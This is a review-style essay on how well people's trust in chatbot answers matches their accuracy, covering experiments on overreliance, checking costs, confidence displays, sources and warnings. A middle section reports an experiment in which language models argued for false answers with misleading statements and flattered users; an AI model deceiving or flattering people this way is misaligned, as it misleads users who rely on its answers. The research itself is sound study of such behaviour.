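Suppose 1,000 people try a chatbot. Half of them think 80% of its answers are right, the other half think 50% are, and nobody ever changes their mind. If 450 of the trusting people and 200 of the doubtful ones become regular users, regular users will estimate on average that 71% of the answers are right, and everyone else will estimate 54%. This gap would look like an effect of experience, but it would exist only because trusting people were more likely to become regular users.

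Other differences between people could have the same effect. In *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro and Veltri (2025) found that people who had never used a language model trusted them less than users did. Trust was also higher among people who were more extraverted or more open to new experiences, and higher among younger men than older women. If these groups also use chatbots more, differences due to personality or age will look like effects of experience in a simple comparison.

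Frequent users may also get better answers. They are more likely to pay for a stronger model, and they may have learned which questions to ask and how to word them. Their higher trust could then be justified even if they are no better than anyone else at spotting a wrong answer.

### When the model changes

Even a user who gets feedback is learning about the model she has been using, and the developer may soon replace it. Suppose she has checked 400 answers from an old model that was wrong 15% of the time and 100 from a new one that is wrong 5% of the time. If she gives all her experience equal weight, she will expect the new model to be wrong 13% of the time, more than twice its true rate.

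A user who counts only recent answers avoids judging a model by its older versions, but she has little evidence to go on. A model that is wrong 10% of the time has about a one-in-nine chance of making no more than two errors in 50 answers, so she could mistake it for one that is wrong 5% of the time or less. Few people carefully check even 50 answers before the next update. As errors become rarer, learning the error rate from experience takes longer.

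Signs that once revealed an error can also disappear when models change. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, the models abandoned the answer they had been told to defend in 8% of conversations where it was false, but in only one of 1,467 where it was true. An abandoned answer was therefore almost certainly wrong. The team had to change models during the project because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5.

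GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5, never backed down in 702 conversations. This is partly because the researchers had removed some questions with wrong answers that were especially hard to defend, but on the remaining questions GPT-4.5 had backed down in 4.6% of the conversations where it defended a false answer. GPT-5 also flattered people much less often (in 8% of conversations, against 40%) and made more misleading statements when arguing for a false answer (84%, against 66%). A user who had learned to wait for the model to back down would not have received that warning from GPT-5.

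## Do users trust language models too much or too little?

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists were asking whether people trust machines enough. Two well-known sets of experiments on trust in simple statistical programs seem to give opposite answers.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm aversion* is reluctance to use a program even when it outperforms people. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, traced it to seeing the program make mistakes. In their first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers for a business school and predicted how well real students had done. Some first made 15 practice predictions, and after each one saw their own prediction, a statistical model's prediction and the true result. Others saw only the model's results, saw only their own, or skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would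 depend on their own predictions or the model's predictions for ten more students.

People would have earned $1.78 on average by choosing the model and $1.38 by relying on themselves. But those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. They rated their confidence in it at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.1 among people who had not seen it perform. Seeing their own, larger mistakes did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

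*Algorithm appreciation* means giving advice more weight because it comes from a program. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same advice, 163 pounds (the true figure was 164). People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way towards it, and those who thought it came from other people moved theirs 30%. Forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction gave similar results. Other researchers, when asked to predict the romantic attraction results, expected the opposite.

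The two findings are compatible, because the participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen the model perform preferred it or were indifferent. People's preference for an algorithm also depends on whose judgement it is compared with. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 88% of people chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own.

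Neither finding shows whether people trust programs too much or too little, because someone can trust a program more than a person and still not trust it enough. Logg and colleagues told another group that an algorithm's advice was based on 314 people's estimates. One person's guess adds almost nothing to an average of 314, so participants should have adopted the advice almost completely, but they moved only 34% of the way toward it.

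Two later reviews are also limited because they compare attitudes to AI with attitudes to people, rather than trust with accuracy. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI to humans by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought AI was more capable and the task did not need a personal touch, as in MIT Sloan's example of predicting a product's sales. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) found that consumers were slightly averse to AI on average (0.21 standard deviations), but that this aversion had almost disappeared in the most recent years.

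People seem to take accuracy into account when they know it. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed experiments that reportedly showed that patients always prefer a human. They found that patients preferred the human when the two had equal records, but clearly preferred the AI when they knew it performed better. Chatbot users rarely know the chatbot's record on the questions they ask.

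### What experiments with language models find

In most experiments with language models from 2025 and 2026, people accepted too many wrong answers, especially when they could not check an answer and had no firm view of their own. People who had a chatbot almost stopped saying "I don't know" to questions about films, although the chatbot's answers were nearly always wrong. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, models persuaded unsure participants much more often than confident ones.

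Expertise also reduces reliance on wrong advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, tutors gave a wrong answer 66% of the time when the AI's suggested label was wrong, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online. But experts can also discount good advice. Logg and colleagues found that 70 national security professionals gave little weight to any advice, and their forecasts were less accurate than lay people's when the advice came from an algorithm. Some doctors may similarly have ignored correct advice from GPT-4.

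Telling people that an answer came from AI makes less difference. It slightly lowered trust in medical advice and had almost no effect on trust in search answers. Users' stated trust also differs from their reliance. Many say in surveys that they doubt chatbots' accuracy, but most people in the experiment with GPT-5 adopted its answer the first time it disagreed with them.

Underreliance is easier to find among people who have their own answers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with help from two AIs. The teams missed correct advice (3.9%) more often than they were misled by wrong advice (1.7%). But the 3.9% may be a share of all questions, because the teams switched to the AI's answer only 68% of the time on average in what appear to be cases where it could have helped them. If so, the 3.9% could be higher simply because correct advice was more common. The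 teams' skill at answering questions did not predict how well they used the AIs.

Jones and colleagues found that a poor record counted against GPT-5 more than against human advisers, which resembles the asymmetry that Dietvorst and colleagues reported. But Jones and colleagues' participants did not know whether their adviser was GPT-5 or a human, so a special intolerance of machines' mistakes cannot easily explain their result.

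These experiments support the claim that people often fail to reject wrong answers. They are much weaker evidence that people trust today's models too much overall, because the researchers usually included a far higher share of wrong answers than users would normally see.

### People with AI against the better of the two

If people knew when to accept an AI's advice, a person with an AI should do at least as well as either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

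The outcome depended heavily on which was better. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations over people alone. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate this:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
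| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The accuracy of a person with AI equals the AI's accuracy, minus the share of cases where the person changed a right answer to a wrong one, plus the share where the person corrected a wrong one. With hotel reviews, people made more right answers wrong than they corrected, so they scored 4 points lower than if they had accepted all of the AI's advice. With birds, they scored 17 points higher than the AI alone.

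Thomas Malone, a co-author of the study, suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. His suggestion explains the result for birds well, but it isn't needed to explain the result for hotel reviews, because someone who followed the AI in a random selection of cases and otherwise used her own judgement would also score between 55% and 73%.

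The losses show that when the AI was better than the people using it, overruling it did more harm than good. But the same people may also have accepted many wrong answers, so the losses don't show that people generally trust AI too little.

Few of these experiments can have used chatbots. The search covered studies published up to June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, and about 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. Only about 10% came from tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image. In those tasks, the combination did better than the better of the two by 0.19 standard deviations, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

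The experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers that reported them and found that only ten included groups who were told the correct answers. With such feedback, people working with AI did slightly better than the better of the two alone (0.12 standard deviations), and without it slightly worse (−0.17), though the evidence for a difference is tentative. Berger and colleagues argue that the original result underestimates what people could achieve with AI. It may still be a fair guide to everyday chatbot use, where feedback is also rare.

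*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer meta-analysis, covers only language models in medicine and includes ten studies. In the two that scored diagnosis and management together, having a model raised scores by about 5 percentage points. But the predicted range for a new study runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41, so the average is a poor guide to the effect elsewhere. People with a model did not always do better than the model alone.

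People and models can complement each other when nobody has to decide whose answer to accept. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses, groups combining people and models were more accurate than either alone because the two make different errors. A doctor who disagrees with a single suggestion from a model still has to work out which of them is wrong.

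### Making both errors at once

The same people can rely on AI too much and too little. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of all cases, rejecting correct advice in 20.8% and wrong advice in 9.7%. They made good decisions in about 64% of cases. These figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the advice was correct, and that participants rejected about 28% of the correct advice and accepted about 61% of the wrong advice.

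Participants in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) answered questions with help from a chatbot. They answered correctly 67% of the time when the chatbot was right, so they often failed to use its correct answers. When it was wrong, they answered correctly only 25% of the time. They were also slightly more confident than when it was right, perhaps because its wrong answers matched their intuitions.

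When people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, changing how much they trust answers overall only trades accepting wrong answers for rejecting right ones, or the reverse. The table shows this for a user who receives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. It assumes that she accepts every answer that seems convincing enough, and that how convincing answers seem follows a bell curve, with right answers somewhat more convincing on average than wrong ones. An AUC of 0.60 is typical of the experiments in which people judged answers they could not check.

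| User's attitude | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected if AUC is 0.60 | Right answers rejected if AUC is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 20 | 617 | 149 |
| Moderate | 50 | 324 | 31 |
| Trusting | 80 | 104 | 4 |

If a general warning about chatbots turned the user with an AUC of 0.60 from trusting to sceptical, she would accept 60 fewer wrong answers but reject 513 more right ones. Praise for chatbots would do the reverse. She could reduce both errors only by getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

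A user who is this poor at telling right answers from wrong ones may do best to accept every answer. The trusting user rejects 20 wrong answers but also 104 right ones, which is better than accepting everything only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about five times as bad as rejecting a right one.

### When is it reasonable not to check?

Users don't have to choose between accepting and rejecting an answer, because they can often check it. Checking is worthwhile when

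(1 − p) × d × L > c

where p is the probability that the answer is right, d is the chance that checking would reveal an error, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer and c is the cost of checking. The left side is the loss that a check prevents on average.

Suppose a mistake would cost $100, and checking an answer takes $3 worth of time and catches 80% of errors. If the model is right 95% of the time, checking saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $100 = $4 per answer on average, so it is worth doing. At 98% accuracy, it saves only $1.60, so the user should accept the answer unchecked. The break-even accuracy is 96.25%. It rises to about 99.6% if a mistake would cost $1,000 and falls to 62.5% if it would cost $10.

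A user who follows this rule will sometimes accept a wrong answer, which counts as overreliance even though her decision not to check was reasonable.

The rule also helps users choose between checks. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a mathematical study of AI agents that pass work to one another, derives a similar rule in which a stricter check is worth using only if its added benefit exceeds its added cost. Suppose a quick search costs $1 and finds 60% of errors. At 95% accuracy, it saves $3. The full $3 check finds another 20% of errors, which saves only $1 more for an extra $2. The quick search is therefore the better choice, even though the full check would be better than no check.

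Checks can also make people reject right answers. If the $3 check made them reject 2% of right answers, at a loss of $50 each, it would cost about 95 cents more on average when the model is 95% accurate. Checking would then be barely worthwhile.

The probability p should be the user's best estimate for the particular answer, so discrimination matters here too. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time and a user doubts 200 of its 1,000 answers. If her AUC is about 0.60, around eight of the 200 will be wrong. Checking all 200 saves $640 and costs $600, a gain of $40. If her AUC were about 0.70, around 12 would be wrong and the gain would be $360.

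Some people say they check much more than this rule would recommend. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% said they always verify what a model tells them, 51% said they do so selectively, and a quarter said they decide based on the likely consequences of an error. Participants in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of long-term users, generally assumed that an answer was wrong until they had checked it. This is sensible for important work, but checking every film title would waste time. People may also check less than they say, since participants in experiments rarely inspected citations.

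Language models can also check too much. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave seven models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a partner's reliability. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of them. In one of those 32, the test cost 0.30 units and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, but six of the seven models paid for it.

### What happens as models improve

If mistakes do the same harm and checks are just as reliable, checking becomes less worthwhile as models get more accurate. Checking as often as made sense with a model that was right 85% of the time can be underreliance when its successor is right 99% of the time.

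The main objection is that the remaining errors may be harder to notice and do more damage. People who rarely see errors may stop looking for them, although there seems to be no direct test of this with chatbots. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that rare errors can be extremely harmful in fields such as radiology, so it may be worth keeping people involved if they can catch those errors. People may also give better models more important work, which would make each mistake more harmful.

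These two possibilities have opposite effects on whether a $3 check is worthwhile:

| Accuracy | Errors a check finds | Loss per error | Average loss without checking | Average saving from a check | Worth $3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | $100 | $5 | $4.00 | Yes |
| 98% | 80% | $100 | $2 | $1.60 | No |
| 98% | 40% | $100 | $2 | $0.80 | No |
| 98% | 80% | $300 | $6 | $4.80 | Yes |
| 98% | 40% | $300 | $6 | $2.40 | No |

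Checking is more worthwhile when errors cost more, but less so when they are harder to notice, because the check misses more of them. In the last row, the user loses more per answer than she did with the less accurate model, and her usual check now costs more than it saves. She would need a better check. An expert who charged $5 and found 95% of the errors would save her $5.70 per answer on average.

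## What brings trust closer to accuracy?

Simply making people more suspicious of a chatbot leads them to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. A measure improves users' judgement only if it reduces their acceptance of wrong answers more than their acceptance of right ones. Many measures that seem successful fail this test, or researchers tested them in a way that can't show whether they pass.

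### Uncertainty in words

People respond strongly to small differences in how a model words its certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% when it began "I'm quite sure it's".

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of hedging with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could look up anything they liked. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

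First-person hedges made people agree with the search engine less often and get more questions right. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that could be due to chance. The gain in accuracy suggests that first-person hedges reduced agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones. If they had reduced both equally, people would have lost as many correct answers as they gained.

This is surprising, because the researchers put hedges on right and wrong answers at random, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They may have prompted people to look things up. Hedges that follow the model's real confidence should help more, as the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues suggested. But according to *The Decision to Verify*, participants who saw the search engine's answers were still less accurate overall than those who worked without it.

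### Uncertainty on screen

Designers can also show uncertainty visually. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people researched products with a language model. On a task where the model tended to make mistakes, 26% of people answered correctly without highlighting, 53% when the display highlighted information the model had low confidence in, and 58% when it also highlighted high-confidence information. On two routine tasks, where the model was mostly right, people's accuracy was high with or without highlighting.

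A good measure should do this, but the evidence comes from one difficult task with an old model. The result also depended on the model having low confidence when it was wrong.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang got less encouraging results in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026). They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. A second saw a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each argument. The fourth saw each word shaded according to how low a probability the model had assigned it.

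| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |
| Each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |

None of the displays made people significantly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Shading individual words raised their acceptance of both by about six points. One possible reason is that a word's probability measures how predictable the wording is, not whether the claim is true. For example, "large" may get a lower probability because "big" would fit as well, while a false claim may consist entirely of predictable words.

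The displays may also have contained little useful information. The researchers tried to balance correctness and the amount of uncertainty across the eight questions. If right and wrong answers showed similar uncertainty, even a careful reader could not have used the displays to tell them apart. Models are often overconfident when they are wrong, so this could easily happen outside the laboratory too.

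The diagram of arguments also led people to check answers less often. They opened a link on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% for people who saw no uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without outside help. The two groups were almost equally accurate (64.6% with the diagram, 65.7% with no uncertainty shown), which fits this explanation but would also fit if the extra checking had achieved little.

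*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on confidence labels. The researchers showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers were badly wrong. One recommended watering a snake plant every day and keeping it in direct sunlight, when it needs little water and indirect light. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

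On average, participants rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62. The confidence label affected ratings about as much as correctness did. It shifted ratings by similar amounts for right and wrong answers, as we should expect from labels unrelated to accuracy.

Without help from the labels, ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.55. We estimate from the figures above that if every right answer had a high-confidence label and every wrong one a low-confidence label, the gap in ratings between the two would double, but the AUC would rise only to about 0.60. People barely used the labels on first sight, but they might learn to give them more weight if they saw that the labels were always right.

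Part of the problem is that people don't agree on what confidence means. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. If the label said 85%, a user who believed this would check the answer less than that number justifies.

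### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Several of the researchers behind the hedging study later tested how people respond to explanations and links to sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers ChatGPT wrote in the summer of 2024. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

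| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

People who saw only the answer did worse than chance because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers often sounded more plausible than the true ones.

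Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Acceptance did rise for both, but more for right answers (11.0 points) than for wrong ones (4.6 points), so explanations mainly made people more trusting without making their judgement worse overall.

Sources clearly brought trust closer to accuracy. People who saw them accepted 6.2 points more of the right answers and 10.0 points fewer of the wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. The experiments by Li and Aral and by Ding and colleagues had shown only that links raise trust overall. The quality of the links probably mattered a great deal. They were real and relevant, and they tended to give accurate information even when the answer was wrong, so anyone who opened one had a good chance of finding the error. Broken links and links that repeat the chatbot's mistake would not have this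 effect.

About 61% of participants never opened a link, and 15% opened at least one for every answer that had them. When the answer was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time but still accepted the wrong answer the other 63%. People who had links but left them closed got it right 24% of the time. Those who opened links may have been more careful to begin with.

Some wrong answers contradicted themselves. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, the model answered yes, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction like this, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations.

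This suggests that people notice contradictions, but it may overstate how much contradictions help them reject wrong answers. People accepted about 73% of the wrong answers that had no explanation, so they did only slightly better with a self-contradictory explanation than with none. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may have been easier for other reasons. No right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment didn't test whether people would reject a right answer because its explanation contradicted itself. Software that highlighted contradictions could still be useful, because about seven in ten people accepted wrong answers they could have caught with simple arithmetic or careful reading.

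### Who checks, and does checking help?

Chatbot users can usually check an answer by searching the web. *The Decision to Verify* tested whether this protects them from wrong answers. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, which was right on three of them. Participants could also use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

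Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended far more on the person than on the question. 82 people opened at least one ordinary web page for every one of the six questions, while 63 never opened any. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong.

The type of checking seemed to matter. People who consulted more AI sources, such as other chatbots or AI search summaries, got more questions right, while those who opened more ordinary web pages did not. *The Decision to Verify* suggests checking with other AI tools, but few people seem to do so. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, comparing several chatbots' answers was one of the least common ways of checking.

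However, the evidence for this advice is weak. People were no more accurate on questions where they consulted more AI sources than they usually did. Those who tend to consult several chatbots may just be better at finding answers. A second chatbot can also repeat the first one's mistake.

The result also understates how well web search works, because the researchers chose questions on which websites disagree. For example, they asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. They counted 2009, for France, as correct, but some sources give 2000, for Estonia. Someone who looks up a film's release date will rarely have this problem.

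Half of the participants used a "warm" version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would accept a wrong answer, after adjusting for other factors. The estimated effect on right answers was almost as large, though not quite statistically significant. Warmth therefore seems to have made people more trusting in general, although *The Decision to Verify* presents the effect on wrong answers as a risk of overreliance. Prior trust in chatbots also increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

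Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, combined a conversational manner with an easy way to check the assistant's answers. According to a Penn State news article on the study (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*), 477 people each asked one question of what they believed was a new AI health assistant. The assistant always gave false information, including a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found it more credible when it was more conversational.

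Some participants saw a small warning icon, some could click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, and some had to click the button to continue. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of the participants who had the option clicked, although people rarely inspect citations. This may be because clicking a button takes less effort than reading a source, and because people are more careful about health. Each participant had only one answer to check, so we don't know whether they would keep clicking if they had many.

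People who chose to click may already have been suspicious, which would make the button look more effective than it was. Because every answer was false, the experiment cannot show whether checking would also have lowered trust in true answers or would have raised it.

### Warnings, friction and training

Most chatbots carry a general warning that they can make mistakes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared such a warning with two other measures in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, about half of it good and half bad, and could change their answers.

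One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify the information. Another group saw the words the model was unsure of highlighted in red or pink. A third group got advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so people had to work it out. The table shows the results on the logic questions when the advice contradicted a participant's first answer.

| Type of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference |
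|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With the answer implied | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

On the two logic questions, all three measures reduced overreliance, but only the reminder significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice (p = 0.04). Bo and colleagues made several such comparisons, so one result at this level could easily be chance. The reminder did not significantly improve the balance when people estimated beans. Two logic questions are not enough to show that the warnings under today's chatbots work, especially as people tend to ignore a message they see every time.

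Making people work for the answer backfired in the bean task. The researchers left the final step of the model's calculation to the participants, who then moved more than halfway towards good advice only 45% of the time, instead of 80%, and towards bad advice 45% of the time, instead of 61%. Many people seem to have ignored the advice because using it was too much trouble.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well. On the logic questions, it rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice. Highlighting also made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful, so a company that judged its product by user satisfaction might remove the highlighting.

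Teaching users might help more than changing the display, which does little, but the trial by Qazi and colleagues could not show whether training on AI protected doctors. People given ground-truth feedback learned how much to rely on an adviser, but not how to spot the adviser's errors.

Practice with an AI's help may not build lasting skill either. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news headlines and images were real or fake. Discussing the items with an AI improved their judgements by 21% on average during the sessions, but by the fourth week their unaided judgement of new items had fallen by 15.3%. This evidence is indirect because the participants judged news rather than a chatbot's answers, but it is a reason to test people without help before concluding that they have learned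 anything.

### Information about the answer

The measures that most clearly brought trust closer to accuracy gave people information about the specific answer they were judging. Good sources did this, and highlighting did too when the model had low confidence on the question it got wrong. Two-sided explanations, which help people see what might be wrong with an answer, may also do this. Warm wording and random confidence labels contain no such information, and they shifted trust in right and wrong answers by similar amounts.

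First-person hedges and reminders to verify are possible exceptions, since they seemed to help without revealing anything about the answer. They may have prompted people to look for information elsewhere. This would explain why the reminder helped with logic questions, where people could reread the argument, but not with estimating the number of beans in a jar, where they had no way to check the count.

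The difference between sources and highlighting matters more as models improve. Suppose users see 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. If sources had the effect they had in the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, users would accept about 59 more right answers and five fewer wrong ones. Now suppose all 1,000 answers contradict what users first thought, and 50 are again wrong. If highlighting had the effect it had on the logic questions, users would accept nine fewer wrong answers but reject 133 more right ones. Highlighting would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least about 15 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

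Even when users have good information about which answers are likely to be wrong, they should often check a doubtful answer rather than reject it. For example, suppose an automatic checker flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones. A user who rejected every flagged answer would lose more than two right answers for each error she avoided. If she looked up the flagged answers instead, she would have 135 to check rather than 1,000, and only ten of the 865 she left unchecked would be wrong.
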